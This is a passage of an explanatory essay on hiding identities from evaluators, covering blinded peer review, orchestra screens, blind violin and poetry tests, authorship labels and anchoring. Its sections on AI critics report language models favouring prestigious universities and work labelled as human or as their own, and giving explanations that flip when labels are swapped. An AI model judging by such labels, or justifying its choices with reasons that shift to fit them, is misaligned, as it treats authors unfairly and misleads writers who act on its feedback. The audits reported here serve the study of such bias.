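Reviewers may not even be able to tell from a byline who will give a good talk. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* followed submissions to another academic conference and found that neither the authors' characteristics nor the review scores predicted the quality of the talks, the number of questions or the size of the audience. Only accepted submissions became talks, though, and differences are harder to detect in a group that reviewers have already selected.

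### How much of the disagreement is noise

That conference had 530 submissions, and at least three blind reviewers and three who saw names scored each one. The two groups' lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by 40%. Two groups of blind reviewers would also have disagreed with each other, so the low overlap doesn't show that the names changed most of the list.

Uchida's data show that the overlap can be misleading. At Cosyne, switching from the scores of reviewers who saw names to blind scores would have replaced 30% of the accepted papers. Uchida estimates that about 25 of those 30 percentage points came from the quirks of individual reviewers and the rest from hiding names. In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Timothy Pleskac similarly calls variability between reviewers "by far the strongest effect we saw". One of his suggestions is to pick a top group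 of submissions and draw lots among them.

A famous older experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, Peters and Ceci took twelve papers by prestigious authors and resubmitted them, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had already published them. Editors and reviewers failed to recognize nine of the papers, and the journals rejected eight of those nine. The rejections could reflect prestige bias, but Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under their original names, and journals that reject most submissions might have rejected many of those too.

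In the study of 530 submissions, the effects of names also differed from those at Cosyne. Reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with senior co-authors, but they also favoured first authors who were PhD students, which Cosyne's reviewers had not done. They rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. Male first authors did slightly better under both systems, with a somewhat larger advantage when names were hidden. These patterns are tentative because the differences between the two systems by seniority, race and gender were no longer significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

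Names therefore don't always help the same people. A developer who tried to correct an AI critic by adding points for students would have helped the wrong group at one of these conferences. Hiding names doesn't require knowing which group the bias favors. It also seems to do little harm to the quality of reviews, since blinded and unblinded scores predicted about equally well which submissions would later appear in a journal.

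### When authors can choose

Some publishers let authors decide whether to hide their names. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied 156,015 submissions to the 57 journals of IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics. Between November 2020 and December 2021, IOP began encouraging authors at most of these journals to remove their names, but did not check whether they had. Authors anonymised 22% of the submissions that followed.

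Prominent authors anonymised their papers less often. Smirnova and colleagues counted first authors as prominent if their work had more than 100 citations. These authors' odds of anonymising a paper were 31% lower than those of authors with no citations, after adjusting for the journal and other factors. Even so, 19% of the prominent authors chose to anonymise, which meant giving up an advantage, though some may not have known they had it.

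IOP introduced the policy at different journals in different months, so Smirnova and colleagues could compare the change at a journal that had just switched with the change over the same period at journals that hadn't. The table shows the estimated effects on papers that went out to reviewers, in percentage points.

| First author's earlier citations | Positive first review | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|
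| None | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| More than 100 | −1.0 | −2.2 |

The effects in the last row could be due to chance. The editors who decided which papers to send out for review saw the authors' names under both policies. Their decisions did not change significantly, as one would expect if the policy worked by hiding names from reviewers.

These figures describe the effect of offering anonymity, which most authors declined. For uncited authors who removed their names, Smirnova and colleagues estimate that anonymity raised the chance of acceptance by 19 points. This estimate assumes that the policy affected decisions only through anonymisation, which could be wrong if reviewers began to draw conclusions from whether a paper showed its authors' names.

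The main danger of letting authors choose whether to hide their names is that famous authors may keep theirs on their papers. A missing name then suggests that the author is not famous, so hiding it no longer protects anyone. An AI critic could learn or infer this too. A developer can avoid the problem by removing the byline from every submission.

Voluntary systems also make it hard to measure what blinding does. When several Nature journals offered authors the choice, only 12% chose double-blind review, according to *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (2018). Authors from less prestigious institutions chose it more often. Smirnova and colleagues report that the journals accepted 25% of the double-blind papers, compared with 44% of the others. Because the two groups contained different papers, the comparison cannot show whether the double-blind papers were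 weaker or the others benefited from their authors' reputations.

### What clinical trials add

Medical researchers have compared blinded and unblinded judgments in both of these ways, and the results disagree. In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor judges how well each patient has done. An assessor who knows which patients got the new treatment may see the improvement they hoped for.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, a 2012 review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, pooled 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had rated the same patients. The trials included 4,391 patients and measured outcomes with two possible values, such as healed or not healed. Most of these outcomes required a subjective judgment. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36%, measured as an odds ratio. If blinded ratings showed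 a modest benefit, with the treatment multiplying the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, ratings with this average bias would put the figure at about 0.51.

A second review by the same group, from 2013, covered outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of symptoms. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68%. The plausible range was wide, from 14% to 230%, but the first review also found exaggeration.

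MetaBLIND, a 2020 study by Helene Moustgaard and colleagues, compared different trials of similar treatments. It included 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials. For subjective outcomes rated by an observer, the study compared trials with and without blinded assessors in 46 meta-analyses. The ratio of the two groups' odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference and a number below 1 means the unblinded trials reported larger benefits. The plausible range was 0.86 to 1.18, so an average exaggeration of 36% does not fit these data.

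Both results can be correct, because the two designs make different comparisons. When two assessors rate the same patients, the patients' health and treatment cannot explain why the ratings differ. Trials with unblinded assessors may differ from blinded ones in many other ways, including size, patients and how carefully the researchers ran them. These differences could hide a bias or create one. Published reports often describe blinding poorly, so MetaBLIND may have put some trials in the wrong group, which would make the groups look more alike.

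The trials in Hróbjartsson's reviews may also be unusual. Researchers who use two sets of assessors probably expect bias, perhaps because the outcome is hard to judge or the staff believe strongly in the treatment. The average bias in ordinary trials could be much smaller. Moustgaard and colleagues thought that blinding might matter less than people think, or that their method might have missed its effect, and they advised researchers to keep blinding.

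Ratings of the same patient or the same paper are the better evidence of whether a cue sways an evaluator, so the experiments at Cosyne and the finance journal are more informative about the effect of names than the acceptance rates at Nature's journals. But those experiments don't show how much bias would remain in a whole system with several reviewers, an editor and a discussion.

### AI reviewers and famous universities

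An AI reviewer can read the same paper under many different author names. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They added an invented author and a real university to each paper, using eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, and compared the ratings each paper received under the two groups.

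The models gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, and most comparisons ended in a tie. When the ratings differed, the highly ranked university's version usually got the higher one. For example, on papers that ICLR had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated that version higher in 25.2% of comparisons and the other version higher in 7.4%.

Identical ratings can hide a smaller bias. Before a language model writes a rating, it computes a probability for each number it might write. Suppose it gives a 6 a probability of 80% and a 7 a probability of 20% under one university's name, but 65% and 35% under another. If the software always picks the most likely number, the rating is 6 under both names. But the expected rating, which is the sum of each number multiplied by its probability, is 6.2 under the first name and 6.35 under the second.

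Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated these expected ratings for the seven models whose probabilities they could use. The table shows the results for two of those models on accepted papers, as percentages of all comparisons.

| Model and measure | Highly ranked university ahead | Lower-ranked university ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, final rating | 4.3 | 1.5 | 94.2 |
| Ministral 8B, expected rating | 68.6 | 26.6 | 4.8 |
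| Llama 3.1 70B, final rating | 1.7 | 1.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, expected rating | 56.8 | 27.7 | 15.5 |

The probabilities consistently lean toward the highly ranked universities, although the final ratings alone might make these models seem almost neutral. The lean isn't necessarily large, because a difference of 0.01 counts as a win just as a difference of 1 does.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that the models' later training, which aims to make them behave well, may have masked a bias without removing it. That is possible, but rounding would produce the same pattern, because a small shift usually disappears when the model has to choose a whole number. Showing that training had hidden the bias would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

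A small shift can still matter because many applications pick the rating at random according to the model's probabilities, so a paper with a 35% chance of a 7 will get one more often than a paper with a 20% chance. The shift can also decide whether a paper near the pass mark is accepted. One of the nine models, QwQ 32B, would have accepted 21.4% of ICLR's rejected papers when they carried a highly ranked university's name and 17.5% when they carried a lower-ranked one. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers with the highly ranked name and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one.

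Other signs of status had similar effects. Nearly all the models more often gave the higher rating to a senior researcher than to an undergraduate with the same paper, and all of them favoured an author with 100 publications at top venues over one with none. Gender had smaller effects, which varied between models. Mistral Small tended to favour women's names, for instance, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite leaned toward men's in some comparisons.

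Some of the written reviews mentioned the university. One included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University). Another treated an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources. A few raised the rating slightly to give the less famous institution the benefit of the doubt. Reading a critic's explanations can reveal a bias, but the score may depend on the university even when the review never mentions it.

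### A second audit and its limits

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, far more intensively. They combined ten articles from the journal *PNAS* with 40 invented authors and four universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, and two less famous public universities in the same states represented low prestige. The model answered five prompts, two as an editor and three as a reviewer, and gave 402,500 responses in all.

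Papers from the less famous universities got lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller, and mostly no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Women fared worst relative to men at the less famous universities, where they got lower reviewer scores and more recommendations to reject than their university's prestige alone would explain.

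The model was also harsher on papers with no author listed. Adding a name and university lowered the rate of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Cosyne's blind reviewers likewise gave lower scores overall. A developer who removes names from a critic's input should therefore recheck the pass mark, because one that suited named papers may be too strict for anonymous ones.

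These results are less general than the huge number of responses suggests. Repeating a prompt thousands of times measures the bias precisely for ten papers, but gives little information about how much it varies between papers. An AI critic might also rely more on a university's name when a paper is weak or hard to judge, which this experiment could not detect because all ten papers had appeared in a leading journal.

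Both audits tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Howell and colleagues' paper is from August 2026, but they collected their responses between December 2024 and February 2025. Not every model showed the bias, since the authors' prestige barely affected Qwen2.5-VL's scores. The much newer Gemini 4 Argon did respond to authors' names in Popov's experiment. That experiment tested names on four texts rather than universities on research papers, but it gives no reason to think that newer models have stopped responding to bylines.

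## Hiding who or what made creative work

Orchestras hide their applicants more thoroughly than most journals hide their authors. At a blind audition, each musician plays behind a heavy cloth or room divider, and the jury knows them only by a number. Some orchestras roll out a carpet so that footsteps won't reveal the player's sex. Without one, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the sound of footsteps himself.

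Most major American orchestras introduced screens in the first round of auditions between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. Women made up about 10% of new players before 1970 and about 35% by the 1990s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) tried to measure how much of this change the screens caused.

### Comparing musicians with themselves

They collected audition records from eight orchestras, dating from the late 1950s to 1995. The records covered 7,065 musicians and 588 audition rounds. Many musicians played in several rounds, so the records include 14,121 person-rounds, meaning one musician's appearance in one round.

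Women did worse relative to men when auditions were blind from start to finish. Their success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's in those auditions and 0.6 points above in others. Goldin and Rouse suspected that this was because screens had attracted less qualified women, though they could not confirm it from their data. They therefore compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen, so differences in lasting ability can't explain the result.

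The table shows how often these musicians succeeded, with the number of attempts. It leaves out preliminary rounds that led to a semifinal, because only three of those took place without a screen.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
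| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

In the preliminary round, women's success rate was 9.3 percentage points higher with the screen and men's was 2.3 points lower. The change for men shows how screened auditions differed for musicians in general, so Goldin and Rouse subtracted it from the change for women, leaving a relative gain of 11.6 points. The same subtraction gives women a relative gain of 28.1 points in finals and a relative loss of 25.6 points in semifinals.

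Adjusting for the year, the size of the audition and other factors changed these figures only a little, to +11, +33 and −24 points. But the standard errors were 7, 18 and 13 points, so none of the three results was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their main estimates "do not pass standard tests of statistical significance" and that one result persistently went the other way. They suggested that juries wanted more women in the finals and could favour women in the semifinals only when there was no screen. This is possible, but it is a guess made after seeing the data. If it is right, the screen removed a bias against women in some rounds and a bias in their favour in another.

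The effect on who got the job was even harder to measure. A completely blind audition raised a woman's chance of winning, relative to a man's, by about 1 percentage point. That would be a large effect, since fewer than 3% of applicants won, but the standard error was 1.3 points. Goldin and Rouse also estimated from the lists of players at 11 orchestras that screens explained about 30% of the rise in women's share of new hires, but this estimate was also too uncertain to rule out no effect.

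### The famous 50%

Most people who cite the study repeat its conclusion that the screen made a woman 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds. The figure appears to come from the rise from 19.3% to 28.6%, an increase of 48%. With so few attempts, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 21. The conclusion also mentions a "severalfold" increase in a woman's chance of winning the final. For that increase, the table shows four successes in 17 attempts with a screen and two in 23 without.

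Nearly two decades later, the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen criticised the study in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. He pointed out that the unadjusted figures favoured men in blind auditions and that the samples of repeat applicants were too small to support a conclusion. The main analysis had one p-value below 0.05 (0.042, for finals). Pallesen noted that it came from a table with at least eight tests, and a standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, giving about 0.33. The original p-value also came from a test of whether women did better with a screen, not whether they gained more from it than men did.

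The statistician Andrew Gelman reached a similar verdict, writing that "the data are too noisy to form any strong conclusions" (quoted by Hot Air, 2019). He also complained that he could not work out where the 50% came from. In The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), Goldin replied that the number applied only to people who had auditioned both with and without a screen, and only to certain stages. Faye Flam, who wrote the article, added that noisy data don't prove that the screen had no effect or that orchestras didn't discriminate.

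Comparing musicians with themselves was a sensible design, and most of its estimates lean toward a benefit for women. But the evidence is too weak to show that screens caused much of the change in orchestras, or to justify using the 50% figure to predict what blinding would do elsewhere. The case for hiding the player during an audition doesn't depend on that figure, because a player's sex is irrelevant when the jury is judging how well they play a set passage.

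### Expecting a woman to play the flute

More recent French records suggest one reason an average effect on women could be hard to find. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, gathered data on 322 competitions at 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They analysed 1,339 performances from later rounds, using only rounds whose players had come through a blind round, so juries that could see the players had not already shaped the group of candidates.

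Parodi and colleagues asked whether the effect of a screen depended on who usually plays the instrument. In French orchestras, for instance, most trombonists are men and most flautists are women. The values below come from their model. Each is a woman's odds of passing a round divided by a man's, so 1 means equal odds.

| Women among players of the instrument | With a screen | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|
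| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With a screen, the sex that was rarer on an instrument did better. Parodi and colleagues think this is because a girl who takes up the trombone meets more discouragement than a boy does, so the women who persist are unusually good. Without a screen, juries favoured the more common sex. A bias against women trombonists and a bias for women flautists could cancel out in an average over all instruments.

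The orchestras did not assign screens at random, so other differences between rounds could have contributed to the pattern. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. An AI critic might similarly prefer a woman's name on a romance and a man's on a war novel, so its builder should compare names within each genre.

### Judging music with the sound off

A screen also hides a musician's clothes, posture and movements. In experiments published in 2013, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay gave people six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Some people heard only the sound, some watched a silent video, and some got both. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) describes her work and adds a new experiment.

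When Tsay let people choose what to judge from, with a bonus for right answers, 58.5% chose sound alone, although people did best with silent video. Professional musicians were no better at judging. They picked the winner 47.0% of the time from silent video and 25.7% from sound, while guessing would give 33.3%.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices in one of Tsay's experiments and in later ones. The middle three rows come from *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018).

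| Experiment | Silent video | Sound only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, non-musicians | 46.4 | 28.8 | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 38.7 | 29.7 | 36.4 | 33.3 |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips of winner and runner-up | 51.1 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 50 |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and somebody eliminated earlier | 45.2 | 68.4 | 63.6 | 50 |
| Vogt and colleagues, violinists | 50.5 | 35.1 | 38.0 | 33.3 |

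Mehr and colleagues concluded that Tsay's effect was real but narrow, because silent video no longer beat guessing once they changed the clips. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, replied that people in the second of these experiments had still done better with silent video than with sound. They also tested 155 participants, using competitions for piano and for the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed instrument. For both instruments, sound became more useful relative to video when the two players differed more in quality. Video had a clear advantage only in close piano contests, and sound only in unequal shamisen contests.

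The silent clips may also have contained hints unrelated to the players, such as a camera that stayed longer on the favourite. Vogt and colleagues therefore chose violin clips with similar camera angles, camera movement and music. Their 104 participants still picked the winner from silent video about half the time.

These experiments can't show that competition juries judge by sight. A choice counted as correct when it matched the original jury's verdict, and that jury had both seen and heard the players. Silent video could predict the verdict because jurors reward dramatic gestures. It could also do so if jurors judge only the sound but the best players tend to move in a distinctive way. Telling these explanations apart would require a second jury that heard the full performances without seeing them.

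The results suggest that looks matter most when the performances are hard to separate by ear. If AI critics are similar, a test that pairs a brilliant story with a terrible one will make a critic look fairer than it is. Most real decisions about prizes and publication are between works closer in quality.

### Violins and poems without names

Few makers have a reputation as great as that of the violin maker Antonio Stradivari, who died in 1737. Claudia Fritz and colleagues tested whether violinists would still prefer instruments like his without knowing which they were. In *Player preferences among new and old violins* (2012), 21 experienced violinists wore dark goggles while they tried three new violins and three old Italian ones, two of them by Stradivari. The most popular violin was new and the least popular was a Stradivari. In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*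 (2014), ten well-known soloists had more time and the use of a concert hall. Six chose a new violin for an imaginary tour, and the soloists guessed which violins were old no better than chance.

*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* objects to this kind of test on the grounds that listeners at a live comparison forget what the last violin sounded like, and that the violins may differ in loudness. Blind tests with recordings, in which listeners can switch back and forth, have favoured Stradivari. Hiding the label therefore does not make up for poor listening conditions.

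Fritz and colleagues found that expert players don't reliably prefer old violins on sound and feel alone. They did not have players rate the same violins with the makers' names visible, so their results don't show how many points the name "Stradivari" would add.

At Cambridge in the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards handed out poems without titles or authors' names, and his audience, mostly undergraduates studying English, wrote comments on them. He published many of the comments in *Practical Criticism* (1929). The readers judged poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins less favorably than one by G. A. Studdert Kennedy, an army chaplain whose verse few critics now admire.

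Richards took this as evidence of how badly the students read, rather than as proof that Donne's fame rests on his name. Many had not understood what the poems said. Others reacted to memories that a poem happened to stir up, or had stock responses to subjects such as death and childhood. Removing the poets' names took away a reason to be respectful, which exposed the students' poor reading but did not improve it.

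The missing information also mattered sometimes. A poem by Alfred Noyes proposes a toast to a king of hearts, and only the title identifies him as the novelist George Meredith on his eightieth birthday. Anyone who removes a story's title page to hide its author should therefore still give readers the title. Whether a critic also needs to know the genre and the author's intent is a larger question.

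Richards's experiment would be hard to repeat with an AI critic, because Donne's sonnets probably appeared many times in its training data, and a model can recognise a famous poem without the poet's name. Blinding works better on unpublished writing, which is what most people want feedback on.

### Human-made and AI-made labels

A kind of maker, such as machines, can also have a reputation. Earlier research found that people think less of paintings, music and news articles when they believe a machine made them. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave people and language models the same test for this bias.

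In one study, researchers used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about an argument on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of the versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 retell the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models saw pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared as Queneau's.

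| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Moving the human label from Queneau's passage to GPT-4's raised the share of people choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points. For the models, the increase was 34.3 points, and each of the 13 models showed a stronger effect than people did on average.

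Both labels changed at once, so we can't tell from these figures whether the human label helped a passage or the AI label hurt it. The original labels also named Queneau, a celebrated author, which might have favored passages credited to him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large each time. They did not repeat the test on people, so some of the 13.7 points may be due to Queneau's fame.

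GPT-4's writing was not the cause either. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14. They chose the AI-written passage over Queneau's 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7% when they were swapped.

One of the styles, the lipogram, shows how far a label can change a judgement. A lipogram avoids a certain letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation contains no "e", while GPT-4's attempt contains nine. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it had the human label, compared with 11 of 38 when it had the AI label. Some praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often with the human label (6 of 33) than with the AI label (12 of 31). The samples are small, but they suggest that the people were checking the rule and many of the models were not.

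### Reasons that change with the label

Unlike the people, the models also had to explain their choices. In the Cockney style, Wright's version uses phonetic spelling to show the accent, while GPT-4's relies on slang such as "geezer". When the labels were correct, models praised Wright's spelling as a serious attempt at the accent and called GPT-4's version standard English with a little slang. When the labels were swapped, one model called Wright's text "nearly incomprehensible", and another called GPT-4's version "more natural and less forced". Swapping the labels raised the share of runs choosing GPT-4's version from 23% to 90%.

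Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second experiment to see how common such reversals were. Each pair came from the same model discussing the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule, that argument favored a different passage after the swap in 30.1% of cases. The figure was only 9.0% for arguments about clarity and 13.1% for those about originality. Queneau's passages are often plainly odder and harder to follow than the AI versions, so the labels may have had less effect on those arguments.

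The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may not describe what caused the choice. The explanations still matter because a writer who asks for feedback will act on them. A critic that knows an AI helped with a draft could advise the writer to remove phrases it would have praised in a human's work.

The experiment is a limited guide to current AI critics. Haverals and Martin tested models available in the first half of 2025, and the one with the strongest bias, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old. The task was to match a given style, which is narrower than judging whether a story is good. The bias can also go the other way, as when Popov's exam answer scored higher with a filename that named Claude.

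Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues in which AI judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and, last, an "unknown" source's. A developer who hides the author should therefore delete the whole author line, because writing "author unknown" may itself bias the model.

### Does a model prefer its own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work from others. It is a concern whenever the same model both writes and judges. Researchers have proposed two main causes. One is familiarity, since a model may favour any text to which it assigns a high probability, and this usually includes its own. The other is recognition, in which the model detects that it wrote the text and favours it for that reason.

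Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that gives its own stories the highest marks may be biased, or it may simply write the best stories.

| | A's stories | B's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 5 |
| Judge B | 5 | 4 |

A rates its own work a point above B's, and B rates its own a point below A's. It looks as if A is vain and B is modest. But the judges agree that A's stories are a point better, and A gives every story a point more than B does. Assume that each score is the sum of the judge's leniency, the quality of the author's work and a bonus, s, for work by the judge itself. Leniency and quality then cancel out of the following sum:

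s = (6 + 4 − 5 − 5) / 2 = 0

The judges gave themselves the first two scores and each other the last two. Neither leniency nor quality affects the result, and in this example there is no self-preference.

Chae and colleagues applied the same idea to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove the effect of prose style, they had each model choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 sets without knowing which model had chosen them. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

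Some judges' raw scores suggested self-preference. On the seven-point scale, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 above. However, nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best, and a smaller Qwen model rated its own sets 0.90 points below the others. Once Chae and colleagues accounted for quality and leniency, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

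That figure leaves out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every set one of two neighbouring scores. With them included, the average was 0.18. Chae and colleagues then kept all ten judges but let the size of the self-preference differ between them, and again found no significant average self-preference. But the differences between judges were large, typically 0.4 to 0.6 points. So although models as a group did not favour their own sets, a particular model might still score its own sets unusually high or low, and anyone who relies on one judge needs to test it for this.

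### "Your own selection"

Labels did affect the scores in Chae and colleagues' second experiment. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than sets credited to "another language model", and all ten judges scored the sets labelled as their own higher on average.

Comparing these scores with the blind ones shows which label made the difference. The table gives the average change for five of the judges.

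| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

As in the first two rows, six of the ten judges raised scores for one label and lowered them for the other. Claude mainly raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for work labelled as not its own. The gap between the two columns is more reliable than either column alone, because Chae and colleagues used the blind scores to match the sets for quality, and scores used to select a sample tend to shift when measured again.

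A general dislike of AI-made work can't explain this gap, since both labels describe an AI's choices. A model's reputation can't explain it either, because neither label names a model. Reputation also seems to matter when labels do name a model. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge.

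The label effect also appeared with complete pieces of writing. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

These experiments distinguish a critic that overrates its own drafts because they are labeled as its own from one that overrates them for another reason. Removing the label should solve the first problem. Refinement loops often label a draft as the model's own work, but they can instead present each draft in a fresh context without identifying its author.

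A critic that prefers its own writing style will still favour its own drafts when the labels are removed, so the developer has to disguise the drafts' style or use a different model as the judge. Chae and colleagues can't say how common this preference is, because their main experiment contained no prose written by the models and the proposals in their study had all been rewritten. A developer can check for it by having the critic score unlabelled stories, some its own and some by other models, and comparing its scores with those of several other judges.

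## Hiding earlier scores and opinions

A critic may see an earlier verdict on a story even when the author's name is hidden. A revised essay may come with last week's mark, and a moderation system may pass on the label that a cheaper model chose. Such a verdict can act as an anchor. A user's own opinion can too, though sycophancy complicates that case. Psychologists have studied anchors since Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment.

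In that experiment, people first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, according to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974).

The anchoring index measures the strength of this pull. It divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

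(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The index would be 0 if people ignored the wheel and 1 if they copied its number. Here, each extra point on the wheel raised the median estimate by about a third of a point.

People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512, presumably because their first few steps produced a smaller result. The right answer is 40,320. A reviewer who forms an opinion of a paper from its first page may anchor on that opinion in a similar way.

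### Why people stay close to an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move toward a more plausible answer and stop too early. If this is right, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in four experiments with 898 participants. In the first, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a certain number. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer for rivers with high anchors than for those with low ones, but a two-minute time limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. The limit may have been too mild, since people who had it did not report feeling more time pressure. However, the other three experiments used different tasks and time limits,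 and none found an effect of time either.

Another explanation is selective recall. Someone who wonders whether an essay deserves a 3 looks for reasons it might, which makes its faults come to mind more easily. An anchor that worked this way would change a critic's comments as well as its score, much as knowing the outcome changed which details seemed important to Fischhoff's readers. Röseler and colleagues think other experiments have falsified this explanation.

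An anchor might also change the numbers people use to express their opinions without changing the opinions themselves. After seeing a score of 3, a reader may feel that a 6 is generous. Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring largely disappeared when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, which would make sense if anchors mainly affect the choice of a number. An AI critic with this problem could give sound advice but a distorted score.

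The least worrying possibility is that people treat the anchor as information. Someone asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 4,000 km may reasonably guess that the question-setter chose a number near the true length. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, partly supports this. The average effect was 0.83 standard deviations and remained large after a correction for publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when the number was random. There is also reason for caution about the size of the effect. Early experiments found strong and consistent anchoring of what people would pay or accept, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020, *Anchoring in Economics*).

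### Sentences, damages and peer review

Anchoring affects experts too. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Anchors shifted legal decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without. The true effects may be smaller, because studies with weak results appear to have gone unpublished.

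Some of these studies make it hard to argue that the anchor was simply useful evidence. Bystranowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which higher demands from plaintiffs raised the damages without making the injury seem any more severe, so participants don't seem to have treated a higher demand as a sign of a worse injury. They also describe studies by Birte Englich and colleagues in which participants, including professional judges, chose prison sentences. A prosecutor's demand influenced the sentence even when participants knew the demand was random. A suggestion from an information technology student also influenced the sentence.

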